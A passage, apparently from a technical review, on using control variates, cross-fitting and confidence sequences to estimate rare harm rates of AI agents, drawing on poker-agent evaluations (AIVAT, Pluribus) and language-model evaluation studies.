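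$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_Y^2 \;-\; \frac{\sigma_{YB}^2}{\sigma_B^2} \;+\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\sigma_{YB}-\sigma_{YB})^2\right]}{\sigma_B^2}\right) + \frac{2\,\kappa^2}{n^2\sigma_B^4}, \qquad \kappa = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y-p)(B-\mu_B)^2\right]$$

The subtracted term is the usual reduction in variance. The next term is the variance added by errors in estimating the covariance, and the last arises because each half is used to correct the other. If the baseline is unrelated to harm, the variance is multiplied by $1 + 2/(n-2)$, an increase of only 0.1% for 2,000 runs.

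In the shared example, the flag removes 18% of the variance and the two sources of added variance put back about 3%, so the variance falls by 15%. At a harm rate of 0.1%, with the same shares of harmful and harmless runs flagged, the reduction is 2.3% and the added variance is 3.2%, so the correction makes the estimate slightly worse than the plain average. By Mani and colleagues' rule of thumb for normally distributed data, the correction should still help, because the flag's correlation of 0.15 is above the threshold of $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, which is 0.03 here. That threshold is too low for rare harms because each half contains only about one harmful run from which to estimate the covariance. With so few harmful runs, a rough coefficient from earlier evaluations is the better choice.

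Mani and colleagues show that when the coefficient is fitted on the same runs it corrects, the usual variance formula always gives a smaller value for the corrected estimate than for the plain average, even when the corrected estimate's true variance is larger. In their test on protein data with 20 labelled cases, the intervals for the corrected estimate contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the plain average or from cross-fitting.

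### Choosing a baseline inside the folds

Cross-fitting also lets the evaluator choose among baselines, provided the choice for each fold uses only the other folds. The choice is then part of the training algorithm, and the proof covers any algorithm. Suppose the evaluator picks for each fold the classifier that gives the lowest estimated harm rate on the other nine folds, instead of reporting the lowest of ten estimates. This is a bad way to choose a baseline, but the final estimate is still unbiased.

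It is sensible to pick the candidate baseline with the lowest variance on runs it did not train on. This requires a second layer of folds, which Re and colleagues call nested cross-fitting. They set aside an outer fold and divide the remaining data into inner folds. They train each candidate on all but one inner fold and measure the variance of its corrected outcomes on the fold left out. After repeating this for every inner fold, they retrain the best candidate on all the inner folds and apply it to the outer fold.

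The procedure requires modest computation. With five outer folds, and the other four serving as inner folds, there are 20 inner comparisons but only ten distinct training sets, because swapping the outer and inner held-out folds leaves the same three folds for training. Five retrained models and one fitted to all the data bring the total to 16 fits per candidate. Re and colleagues needed 14 minutes on a 32-core machine to fit a logistic regression this way, though scoring the candidates took longer.

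The small number of harmful runs is a more serious limit. In the shared example, each inner training set would contain about 12 harmful runs and each inner test set about four. With so few, the evaluator will often fail to pick the best candidate, which makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

### Updating from past runs only

Cross-fitting has to wait until the evaluation is over, because the baseline that corrects run 5 may depend on run 1,900. With past-only updating, the evaluator fixes a baseline $B_t$ and coefficient $c_t$ using runs 1 to $t-1$, carries out run $t$ and corrects it, and only then retrains. Li, Chen and Huang prove that this is valid for poker agents, and the argument carries over directly. Given all the earlier runs, $B_t$ and $c_t$ are constants, so

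$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_t - c_t\left(B_t(X_t) - \mu(B_t)\right) \mid \text{runs } 1,\dots,t-1\,\right] = p$$

The corrected outcomes depend on one another through the baseline, but any two of them are uncorrelated, so the variance of their average is still easy to compute.

Every choice that affects run $t$, including tuning and model selection, must be based only on earlier runs. The evaluator can't go back and apply the better baseline available after run 1,900 to run 5. The tasks must also arrive in random order. If the dangerous ones came last, the expected outcome of the next run would change during the evaluation and would no longer equal $p$.

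The baseline is weak early on because it has few harmful runs to learn from. The training data contain about one harmful run after 100 runs, and an average of about ten over the whole evaluation, compared with 18 under ten-fold cross-fitting. Li, Chen and Huang prove that this disadvantage fades in a long evaluation if the total excess variance grows more slowly than the number of runs. They also point out that the situations an agent reaches least often hold back learning. For a rare harm, those situations are likely to be the ones that matter.

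### When tasks repeat

Suppose the evaluator runs 200 tasks ten times each to estimate the harm rate for a wider population of tasks. If each fold contains one run of every task, each baseline trains on the nine other runs of the tasks it will correct. A predictor that memorises each task's observed harm rate and outputs 0 on new tasks will then have residuals that average zero, and its predictions over the pool of new tasks will also average zero. The reported harm rate therefore averages 0%, as it would without cross-fitting.

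Keeping all runs of a task in one fold solves the problem, because every held-out task is then as new to the baseline as the tasks in the pool. *Inference in High-Dimensional Panel Models* (2025) applies the same principle to repeated measurements of the same units by splitting the data so that the two parts share no cluster. Re and colleagues likewise assign whole chains of dependent samples to folds. Under past-only updating, the evaluator should retrain the baseline only after finishing all the runs of a task.

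*On the use of cross-fitting in causal machine learning with correlated units* (2026) argues that such special folds are unnecessary. It proves that the bias from ordinary folds becomes negligible in large samples when clusters stay limited in size, and it cites simulations in which ordinary folds did as well or better. However, this large-sample result does not make the estimate exactly unbiased in an evaluation with 200 tasks, and grouping the runs by task takes almost no extra work.

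For a fixed benchmark, the evaluator can spread a task's runs over the folds without causing bias, because the tasks are not a random sample and separate runs of one task are independent of each other. A baseline that reads only the task still does not reduce variance, but a value function that follows events during the run can learn from the task's other runs which steps tend to lead to failure. This step-by-step correction needs no pool of tasks, so a task's runs can be split across folds even when the target is a wider population. Only the task-level correction requires all of a task's runs to be in the same fold.

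The standard error must also account for the grouping of runs by task. *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that when data are correlated within clusters, intervals from the standard formula can contain the true value far less often than they should. In the earlier case of 200 tasks with ten runs each, where 2% of tasks carry a 50% chance of harm, treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.22 percentage points instead of 0.52, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 60% of the time. The simplest remedy is to average the ten corrected outcomes for each task and compute the standard error from the spread of the 200 averages. The paper also covers clusters in which only some items are labeled, which would suit an evaluator who pays people to review a few runs of each task.

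### Intervals when few runs are harmful

The intervals so far treat the estimate as normally distributed, which works poorly when harm is rare. For the plain average over 2,000 runs, the nominal 95% interval behaves as follows:

| True harm rate | Expected harmful runs | Contains the true rate | Entirely too low | Entirely too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.25% | 5 | 87% | 12% | 1% |
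| 0.1% | 2 | 86% | 14% | under 1% |

Nearly all the errors make the agent look safer than it is. A sample that happens to contain few harmful runs gives a low estimate and a small standard error, so the interval is too narrow. A baseline that removes a fifth of the variance does little to change this.

For the plain count, the evaluator can instead use the exact binomial interval, which is valid at every sample size. With 20 harmful runs out of 2,000, it extends from 0.61% to 1.54%. This interval doesn't apply to corrected outcomes, because they are no longer 0 or 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a substitute that is also valid for any number of runs. It combines an interval for the average prediction in the pool with another for the average prediction error in the runs, dividing the permitted 5% chance of error between them. It requires only that predictions and prediction errors stay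 within known limits. The resulting interval is wider, partly because prediction errors can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, twice the range of the harm indicator.

A corrected estimate can also fall below zero. Cutting the interval off at zero is harmless because no true rate is negative, but replacing negative estimates with zero raises the average estimate and so introduces bias.

No baseline can justify a 95% upper bound on the harm rate below about $3/n$ when none of the $n$ runs is harmful. Suppose a method always reported an upper bound below 0.14% after 2,000 harmless runs. An agent that does harm on 0.14% of tasks, in a way unrelated to the baseline, would complete all 2,000 runs without harm about 6% of the time. The reported bound would be wrong each time, so the method would exceed its allowed error rate of 5%. A smaller upper bound requires further evidence or assumptions about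 where harm can occur.

### Stopping early

Evaluators often want to check results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. This is a mistake with an ordinary 95% interval, because each check is another chance of a false finding. Li, Chen and Huang simulated 2,000 poker agents with no true advantage, checked the interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th, and stopped at the first apparent effect. They found a false effect for 61% of the agents.

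A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ that contains the true rate at every look simultaneously:

$$P\left(p \in C_t \text{ for all } t \ge 1\right) \ge 0.95$$

The evaluator can stop at any time, for any reason, and still report the current interval. Updating the baseline using only past data suits this well because each corrected outcome has expected value $p$ given everything before it.

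The extra freedom makes the intervals wider. Li, Chen and Huang mainly use an approximate sequence that adapts to the observed variance. Even when tuned for a look at 2,000 runs, its interval extends about 3.0 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. For a harm rate of 1%, that is 0.68 percentage points instead of 0.44. Reaching the ordinary width would take about 2.4 times as many runs. The sequence has only a long-run guarantee, and in the simulation it gave a false effect for 10.4% of agents, about twice the nominal 5%.

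Their exact alternative is valid from the first run but requires the evaluator to declare the range of possible corrected outcomes. The method resembles a series of bets against wrong values of the true rate, with the stake on each outcome capped at one half. After $t$ runs the stakes total at most $t/2$. The half-width, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least $\log(2/\alpha)$ divided by this total, where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error. For outcomes that span a range $R$, this gives

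$$\text{half-width} \;\ge\; \frac{2R\,\log(2/\alpha)}{t}$$

No reduction in variance can lower this floor, and corrections raise it because they widen the range:

| What the evaluator corrects | Range of corrected outcomes | Floor after 2,000 runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.37 |
| The permission step alone | 1.16 | 0.43 |
| The task flag, with coefficient 0.247 | 1.247 | 0.46 |
| 50 steps, with any predicted values from 0 to 1 | 101 | 37 |

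In the last row, each step can move the outcome by up to one in either direction, so an exact interval after 2,000 runs is useless however well the correction works. Bringing the floor down to 0.4 points would take about 187,000 runs. The evaluator can correct fewer steps, or prove a tighter bound from the structure of the task, as Li, Chen and Huang did for a small poker game. The largest observed outcome can't serve as the bound, because the guarantee requires a limit that also holds for unobserved outcomes.

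### What to fix, log and publish

Before the first run, the evaluator should write down:

- the target, either a fixed benchmark or a population of tasks, and how they will sample the tasks and the pool;
- the rule for deciding which runs count as harmful, and how they will treat crashes;
- the baseline, or the full training procedure with its candidates, folds and random seed;
- the coefficient or the rule for fitting it, the number of runs or the stopping rule, and any declared range.

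Chen and colleagues' planning formula belongs at this stage too, since it shows whether the expected saving justifies the trouble.

During the evaluation, the log should record every run in order, with its task, recorded outcome, prediction, fold and baseline version. Li, Chen and Huang recommend marking missing or invalid runs instead of silently renumbering the rest. For past-only updating, the log should also include the time of each retraining, so others can confirm that each baseline was trained before the runs it corrected. For step-by-step corrections, it should include the probabilities from which the software sampled.

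Evaluators should first report the uncorrected rate, the number of harmful runs and the exact binomial interval, adjusted for repeated tasks where necessary. Next to these, they should report the corrected rate, even if it is negative, with its interval, the variance ratio, and the baseline's averages over the runs and over the pool. If they stopped early, they should release all corrected outcomes up to that point so that others can recompute the interval. They should report any departure from the plan next to the figure it affects.

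## Experiments with poker-playing agents

Poker is the best-tested setting for control variates. Luck dominates the result of any single hand, so evaluators need the extra precision. The probability of every card is known exactly, so they can correct for the luck of the deal. A computer can also solve a small version of the game completely, which gives a true value to check the estimates against.

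Most of the experiments use Texas hold'em. Each player holds two private cards, the dealer reveals five public cards in stages, and the players bet between stages. Limit games have fixed bet sizes, while no-limit games let a player bet all their chips. Researchers measure winnings in big blinds (a forced bet that opens each hand) or in thousandths of a big blind per hand. Players regard a win rate of 100 thousandths of a big blind per hand as huge.

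Even differences that large are hard to detect. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 no-limit hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand, yet according to Burch and colleagues the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

### Learned baselines and replayed cards

White and Bowling were the first to learn the value function from data instead of having experts write it. Their function was a weighted sum of features, such as the probability that a player's cards beat a random hand, multiplied by the money in the pot. For the two-player games, they chose the weights that minimised the variance on 450,000 training hands, then measured the standard deviation on 50,000 other hands. The standard deviation fell by 62% in two-player limit poker, 23% in two-player no-limit and 18% in six-player limit. Because the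 number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, these reductions cut it by factors of 6.8, 1.7 and 1.5. The 62% reduction was achieved with an older, expert-written value function as an extra feature, and without it the reduction was 58%.

They also tested how well a baseline transfers to other players. On matches between a program and humans, a value function trained on program-against-program hands left only 8% more variance than one trained on program-against-human matches. This is encouraging for evaluators who freeze a baseline trained on earlier agents, though all these players were playing the same game.

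A simpler method, from *Baseline* (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, 2013), needs no value function. It has any available poker program play against itself with the cards from the real match, and uses the program's winnings as the control variate. When a player gets good cards, the program playing those cards will usually win too. The program's expected winnings are exactly zero, because one side's gain is the other's loss and each side is equally likely to get the better cards. Because the program plays partly at random, the paper replays each deal 50 times and averages the results.

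In three-player limit poker, the replayed baseline cut the standard error by 22% to 50%. The usual alternative, replaying every deal with the real players in each other's seats, increased the standard error for five of the nine programs. In two-player no-limit poker, the replayed baseline cut the standard error by only about 1% to 19%, and in two matches against humans it cut individual players' standard errors by 18% to 35%. Davidson and colleagues estimated the coefficient from the same hands it corrected, which they acknowledge introduces bias. With one coefficient and 180,000 hands in the computer matches, that bias should be negligible.

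### Adding a known strategy

AIVAT adds corrections that use a known player's strategy, and in no-limit hold'em these made far more difference than correcting for the cards:

| Experiment | Known probabilities | Standard deviation per hand, before and after | Times fewer hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Bowling, two-player limit | cards | 5.67 → 2.17 | 6.8 |
| White and Bowling, two-player no-limit | cards | 42.3 → 32.4 | 1.7 |
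| White and Bowling, six-player limit | cards | 28.0 → 22.9 | 1.5 |
| Burch and colleagues, two-player no-limit | cards | 26.0 → 21.3 | 1.5 |
| Burch and colleagues, two-player no-limit | cards and one player's strategy | 26.0 → 8.1 | 10 |

The value function used for the last two rows was crude because it came from a heavily simplified version of the game that did not distinguish between most card situations. The tenfold saving remained when the opponent was a much stronger program than the one that supplied the values.

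Burch and colleagues checked their estimates for bias in Leduc hold'em, a miniature game in which each player holds one card and the dealer reveals one more. They matched a near-perfect player against one that called or raised at random. The near-perfect player's true advantage was 0.69358 chips per hand. After 100,000 hands, all five of their corrected estimates were within 1.2 standard errors of that value.

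The same match shows that correcting more steps can increase variance. When the near-perfect player's strategy was known, the correction reduced the standard deviation from 5.76 chips to 1.44. Correcting the random player's choices as well raised it to 1.78. The value function was based on the assumption that both sides played well, so its estimates of the consequences of the random player's moves were inaccurate.

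Perhaps the best-known use of AIVAT is the evaluation of Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit poker that played 10,000 hands against professionals. By chip count, Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. After AIVAT's correction, which used the program's known action probabilities, the result was a gain of 48 with a standard error of 25. Reaching that precision without the correction would have taken about 12 times as many hands.

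### How to make every player win

Kim and Sandholm used the same 10,000 hands to show what happens when the evaluator fits the value function to the data it corrects. They did not have Pluribus's action probabilities, so they corrected only for the cards. Their value function had a separate free parameter for every situation that a deal produced, or could have produced, in the recorded hands.

When all twelve private cards are known, 40 cards remain, so the first three public cards, called the flop, can be any of 9,880 sets. If the flop counts as one event, a single hand can add thousands of free parameters. The matrix for an exact fit, with a row for each hand and a column for each parameter, was too large for a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. Since it had 10,000 rows, this suggests more than a million columns, or over 100 parameters per hand.

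Two hands rarely share the same cards and bets, so the evaluator has parameters for each hand that affect almost no other hand. Suppose it assigns a value of −2,000 to the flop that came up and 0 to the other 9,879. The correction adds the average over all flops, about −0.2, and subtracts −2,000, which raises the result of the hand by almost 2,000. The correction averages zero over all possible flops, because each of the others would have lowered the result by 0.2, but this doesn't prevent bias when the values are chosen after the flop is known.

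In the first experiment, Kim and Sandholm chose the parameters that minimised the variance of the corrected results, the same objective White and Bowling used. All 14 players, 13 humans and Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, 20 times a rate that players call immense. They cannot all have won, because one player's winnings are another's losses. Yet the reported standard errors were only between 25 and 113, so every result looked highly significant. Minimising the variance brings the corrected results closer together, but with this many parameters they can cluster around almost any value.

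In the second experiment, Kim and Sandholm chose a conclusion and fitted the parameters to support it. For each player, they trained one value function to show that the player won and another to show that the player lost. Ten optimisation steps were enough to support either conclusion. Pluribus's estimated winnings were 93 standard errors above zero with one function and 95 below with the other. Even the least extreme results were about 20 standard errors from zero. Kim and Sandholm stress that the original evaluation of Pluribus was sound and that they know of no published use of AIVAT that makes this mistake.

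### Weighting hands by certainty

The same paper proposes a way to reduce variance further. Some statistical models report how uncertain each prediction is, and Kim and Sandholm give less weight to hands whose corrections rely on uncertain predictions. They trained these models by ten-fold cross-fitting. The results for Pluribus, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, were:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Estimated bias |
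|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −70 | 88 | – |
| White and Bowling's linear value function | −98 | 85 | – |
| Gaussian process, equal weights | −25 | 99 | – |
| Gaussian process, weighted by certainty | −22 | 75 | 3 |
| Bayesian linear model, equal weights | −80 | 83 | – |
| Bayesian linear model, weighted by certainty | 0 | 74 | 80 |
| AIVAT with Pluribus's own probabilities | 48 | 25 | – |

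The paper reports that weighting reduces the number of hands needed by 43%. This compares the fourth row with the third, where the correction made the estimate less precise than no correction. Compared with the raw results, the reduction is about 27%. Computing limits restricted the Gaussian process to 1,000 training hands per fold, which probably explains why it did so badly with equal weights.

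Weighting can also cause bias if the weights are correlated with the results. The estimated bias is small for the Gaussian process, but for the Bayesian linear model it is 80, which is more than the standard error. A second Bayesian linear model gave nearly identical figures. Kim and Sandholm argue that weighting should cause no bias under the models' assumptions, because the weights and the results are then uncorrelated. The estimate of 80 suggests that the assumptions fail on this data.

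For harm rates, the bias would probably make an agent look safer than it is, because the most predictable runs tend to be the harmless ones. With the earlier flag, harm occurs in 25% of runs on flagged tasks and 0.258% of runs on the others. If each run is weighted by the inverse of its group's variance, an unflagged run counts about 73 times as much as a flagged one. Without a correction, the estimated harm rate falls from 1% to 0.27%. With half the correct coefficient, it falls to 0.63%. The weighting causes no bias only with the correct coefficient, which gives both groups the same corrected average.

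### Language models against a strong opponent

The cost of poker evaluations matters more when the agents are language models. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, describe a public platform where any agent can play two-player no-limit hold'em against a very strong program and get both raw and AIVAT-corrected results. They had 14 language models play 5,000 hands each. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting cost 1,915 dollars and took 636 hours. They estimate that AIVAT reduces the number of hands needed by a factor of ten, so the same precision without it would have cost about 19,000 dollars for that model alone.

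The platform receives only the action that the language model chooses, not the probability that the model would choose it. The correction therefore relies on the cards and the strategy of the platform's own program, and the estimate still includes the luck in the language model's choices.

With the correction, estimates were precise enough to show whether a change to an agent helped. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) gave language models written advice from poker experts, selected by fixed rules to suit each situation. GPT-5.5's losses fell from 132 ± 25 to 57 ± 21 thousandths of a big blind per hand (reported uncertainties), a difference of 75 with a combined uncertainty of about 33. If the correction cut the variance by a factor of 54, the median in a later analysis of such agents, the combined uncertainty without it would have been about 240, too large to detect the improvement.

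That later analysis, by Li, Chen and Huang, covers 71,439 hands that 15 configurations of these agents played on the platform. Each configuration played between 4,028 and 5,000 hands, and some may share the same underlying model. Variance fell by a factor of 24 to 86.

### How much sooner an evaluation can stop

Li, Chen and Huang measured how much sooner an evaluator could stop by checking the results after every hand. They replayed each configuration's hands in 200 random orders and recorded when the confidence interval first narrowed to a target width. With a target of plus or minus one big blind and the approximate interval, the raw results needed a median of 74 times as many hands as the corrected ones. With a target of plus or minus half a big blind, the corrected results reached it after a median of 56.5 hands, while none of the 15 raw records was long enough to reach it. These agents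 cost 7 to 30 cents per hand, so 56.5 hands would cost about 4 to 17 dollars.

A 54-fold cut in variance should produce a saving of less than 54 times, because the approximate interval is relatively wide after few hands, but the saving was 74 times. A likely explanation is that most corrected results are small and a few are very large, so the variance estimated from the first few dozen hands is usually too low.

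A rough calculation supports this. In 237 of the hands, a player won or lost the full 200 big blinds, and those hands alone imply a raw standard deviation of at least 11.5 big blinds. Dividing by the square root of 54 gives a standard deviation of about 1.6 for the corrected results. At that level, the interval should take about 140 hands to narrow to half a big blind, not 56.5.

With the exact interval, the number of hands needed fell by a factor of only 1.37, based on the 14 configurations that allowed the comparison. The interval's width depends on the declared range of outcomes, which was 200 big blinds in either direction. With that range, even results with no variance would need 2,951 hands to reach a target of one big blind. The records contain at most 5,000 hands, so the largest reduction they could have shown is a factor of about 1.7.

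Li, Chen and Huang call this second comparison descriptive because the range is proven only for the raw results. A player can lose at most the 200 big blinds in front of them. No such limit has been proven for corrected results, although the largest in the data was about 154 big blinds.

### Four baselines in a solved game

To compare ways of obtaining a baseline, Li, Chen and Huang returned to Leduc hold'em, where they could compute the true values. They scored the same 100 sets of 8,192 simulated hands in four ways. The frozen baseline rested on the false assumption that the opponent chose its actions uniformly at random. The past-only baseline used an estimate of the opponent's habits that was updated at intervals from earlier hands only. The ideal baseline was computed from the opponent's true strategy.

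| Baseline | Standard deviation (chips) | Hands to reach ±0.5 | ±0.2 | ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 607 | 3,760 | over 8,192 |
| Frozen | 1.80 | 165 | 754 | 3,078 |
| Past-only | 1.49 | 156 | 649 | 2,280 |
| Ideal | 1.40 | 119 | 473 | 1,786 |

The frozen baseline removed 79% of the variance even though it modeled the opponent incorrectly. Learning during the evaluation raised this to 86%, close to the ideal 88%. The learned baseline hardly helped at the loosest target, because it had learned from few hands by the time the evaluation could stop. At the tightest target, the evaluation stopped 26% sooner with the learned baseline than with the frozen one. In two further pairings where the frozen baseline modeled the opponent incorrectly, learning closed 79% and 77% of the gap in variance between the frozen and ideal baselines. In a third, the frozen baseline was already correct,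 so learning could not reduce the variance further.

Leduc is also small enough that Li, Chen and Huang could prove a limit on the corrected results. A player can win or lose at most 13 chips, and a corrected result can't exceed 117 in either direction. With that limit, the exact interval contained the true value in all 400 simulated evaluations, but it was very wide. After 4,000 hands it extended 0.435 chips to each side, almost exactly the minimum possible for the declared range. The minimum for raw results, whose range is 13, would be nine times smaller.

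### Stopping at the first favourable result

The 61% false-positive rate mentioned earlier, for evaluators who stop at the first apparent effect, comes from a simulation based on the hold'em hands. Li, Chen and Huang shifted each configuration's corrected results so that they averaged zero, pooled them, and drew the simulated agents' hands from the pool. The 1,227 false positives typically came after only 59 hands. With evaluations of 1,000 hands instead of 5,000, the rate was still 51%.

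The approximate interval, recomputed at the moment of each false claim, contained zero in all but one of the 1,227 cases. This caution delays the discovery of real effects. When a true advantage of 0.1 big blinds per hand was added, an evaluator using the approximate interval found it for 81% of agents, after a median of about 960 hands. The evaluator always found an advantage of 0.2, after a median of 173 hands.

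The approximate interval was wrong for 10.4% of agents in this simulation, instead of the nominal 5%. In a separate test on each configuration, its error rate averaged 7.1% over raw and corrected results together and 12.4% for corrected results alone, which implies a rate of about 1.8% for raw results. The correction made the results much less variable, but it also made the approximate interval less reliable. In Leduc, where extreme results are much smaller, the interval was wrong in no more than 2% of 400 evaluations after its settings had been tuned on separate data.

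### From poker hands to rare harms

None of these experiments measured a rare yes-or-no outcome. The proofs still apply to agent failure rates, as do the warnings about fitting a baseline to the same data it is used on and stopping an experiment at a convenient moment. But agent evaluations can't be expected to see the same reduction in variance, because its size depends on features of poker that they mostly lack.

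The largest savings came when the evaluator knew the probabilities behind most of the luck. In no-limit hold'em, correcting for the cards alone saved a factor of 1.5, and on the Pluribus hands White and Bowling's method saved only about 7%. Using a player's strategy as well raised the factor to ten or more. In an agent's run, the evaluator does not know many of these probabilities. White and Bowling suggest, but did not test, a partial remedy for simulated environments, where all chance comes from a random number generator. The evaluator could compare the predicted outcome before and after each random draw and correct for the difference.

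A good baseline is also much easier to learn in poker. Every hand gives a graded result, researchers can generate millions of hands, and game-solving programs can supply good values without any evaluation data. In the shared example, an evaluator has only 2,000 runs to learn from, 20 of them harmful. Replaying the same tasks with an older model would imitate Davidson and colleagues' method, but the older model's harm rate is not zero by symmetry, so the evaluator would need extra runs to estimate it.

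The approximate interval would be a particularly poor choice for rare harms. Suppose an evaluator corrects each run with the task flag and first checks the interval after 30 runs, as in the poker experiments. There is a 37% chance that all 30 tasks are unflagged and all 30 runs are harmless. Every corrected outcome is then 0.74%, so the estimated variance is zero and the interval shrinks to that single value. The evaluation would stop there with the wrong harm rate.

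## Experiments with language models and robots

Researchers have also tried control variates on language models, robots and self-driving cars, where good predictions are harder to get than in poker. The savings range from almost nothing to a hundredfold. None of these studies measured the harm rate of a language-model agent, so the reasons each method did or didn't work matter most for such an agent.

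### Token probabilities

Re and colleagues tested the potential estimator, which corrects for chance at every token, on several kinds of event. In the most successful test, they estimated how often GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, writes each of 7,647 phrases of one to six words taken from English reading passages. They drew 4,000 texts for the potential estimator and another four million to measure how noisy plain counting is.

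Plain counting gets no information about a phrase from a text that doesn't contain it. The potential estimator instead adds up the probabilities that GPT-2 would generate the phrase at each position in the text. These probabilities can be computed almost exactly from GPT-2's token probabilities, so even a text without the phrase is informative. The estimator needs extra computation at each position, and more of it for longer phrases.

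After charging for that computation, Re and colleagues found that half of the phrases needed at most 1.24% of the usual compute for the same variance, and three-quarters needed at most 10%. These shares cover only 3,700 of the 7,647 phrases, because the comparison was too uncertain for the rest. Using the upper end of each phrase's confidence interval raises the median to 2.56%. The saving was largest for the rarest phrases:

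| Frequency of the phrase | Median compute needed, compared with plain counting |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0.15% |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0.58% |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 2.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 13% |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 | 71% |

The opposite happened with the task flag, whose false alarms made it less useful as harm became rarer. A nearly exact probability doesn't produce such false alarms, because it is tiny wherever the phrase is unlikely.

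The estimator also has to average over enough future steps to reduce variance much. When Re and colleagues averaged over only the last token of single-word targets, the variance fell by less than 1%.

Learned baselines reduced variance much less in an experiment in which TinyStories-8M, a very small language model trained on simple stories, continued a prompt for 100 tokens. Re and colleagues estimated the probability that the text's readability score would fall in each of 80 narrow bands. The score depends on the numbers of characters, words and sentences, so they trained predictors on the counts so far and the position in the text. When they used nested cross-fitting to choose among the candidate predictors, the variance fell by a median of 12% across the 64 bands that contained any texts.

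The difference arises mainly from how well the value function predicts the event. A phrase is complete within a few tokens, and the model's probabilities give the likelihood of those tokens. A readability score depends on all 100 tokens, and early counts predict it only roughly. Averaging over the final token alone, with no learning, removed 8% of the variance, so the learned predictors added only a few percentage points. A test on watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals in generated text, fell in between, with a median variance reduction of 36%. The detector counts tokens from a favoured list, so the running count helps predict the final count throughout the text.

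The two experiments also compare the potential estimator with different alternatives: plain counting in the phrase experiment, and importance sampling in the readability experiment. The importance-sampling estimator already drew most of its 6.68 million texts from distributions tilted towards unusual scores. The further 12% gain is equivalent to about 900,000 texts. But scoring the learned baselines took ten 32-core jobs of 50 to 95 minutes each, which is a lot of computing to avoid generating that many texts with such a small model.

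The importance-sampling estimator uses estimated weights, so it is unbiased only in the limit of many samples. Re and colleagues therefore don't claim exact unbiasedness for the corrected version. The experiment shows that learned baselines can reduce variance, but it doesn't test the guarantee of exact unbiasedness that cross-fitting gives when runs are independent and weights are known.

The harm an agent causes can resemble either case. If the harm is writing one particular command, it may be predictable from the agent's token probabilities a few tokens ahead. Re and colleagues mention unsafe calls to other software as a possible target. If the agent can cause the harm in many ways over dozens of steps, the readability experiment is the better guide.

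### Cheap labels beside costly ones

Human judgement is often the most expensive part of evaluating a language model. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) introduces Control Variates Evaluation, a method that reduces the amount needed. It estimates a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's answer to another's, with ties counting as half. An automatic judge compares every pair of answers to provide the baseline, and people compare a random subset to provide the outcomes.

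The share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between the judge and the people. Zhou and colleagues measured it on two public collections of human preferences, Chatbot Arena and MT Bench, and averaged it over pairs of models with at least 100 human labels:

| Automatic judge | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
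| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |

To fine-tune the judge, Zhou and colleagues trained it further on existing human preferences. For each model under evaluation, they left out every comparison involving that model. The gains therefore carried over to models whose answers were not in the fine-tuning data.

The researchers fit the coefficient on the same human labels that it corrected. To check for bias, they repeated each evaluation 1,000 times on resampled data. The error approached zero as the number of labels grew, and the savings in labels closely matched the squared correlations. Using the judge alone gave large errors, even when the judge was GPT-4. The test was slightly generous because the "true" win rate was the human average over the available data, which made the judge's average over the same data an exact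 baseline mean.

Win rates are a favourable case because both outcomes are usually common. Suppose a yes-or-no judge agrees with people three times out of four, whichever answer people prefer, and people prefer each model equally often. The judge's squared correlation with their preferences is 25%, about the same as the best result in the table. A judge of harm with the same error rates would miss a quarter of harmful runs and flag a quarter of harmless ones. At a harm rate of 1%, it would remove only 1.3% of the variance.

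Harm is often easier to recognise than a better answer, though. The judge in the earlier example catches 90% of harmful runs and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. It would remove about 42% of the variance if human reviewers supplied the outcomes.

*Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer* gets its extra information by having the model under test compare two solutions written by other models. Gemini 3 Flash then reads the question, the solutions and the stated preference, and predicts how likely the tested model is to answer correctly. The average prediction comes from ten further comparisons per question.

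The paper estimated the scores of ten models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, from a subset of 50. For all ten, the corrected estimate was closer to the full score than the plain estimate was. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 84.85% on the full set and 94% on the subset, and the correction lowered the estimate to 88.8%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the paper used a subset of 15. The correction made two of the ten estimates worse, because in both cases the plain estimate happened to match the full score exactly.

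It isn't clear why the method worked so well. For each question, the correction averages zero over the possible comparisons, so on average it can't correct for a subset with too many easy questions. It can cancel random variation in an answer only if the comparison carries information about that answer beyond what the question provides. The paper's simulations create this link with a shared noise term. In the real experiments, the answer and the comparison come from separate prompts, and separate random draws from the same model are normally independent once the question is fixed, so the theory predicts no gain. The paper argues that the link exists because the same model produces both, but that alone doesn't create one.

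The ten models were tested on the same questions, so their improvements are not independent evidence. Repeating the experiment with a different subset and with other helper models gave mostly similar results. A test over many random subsets would be more convincing.

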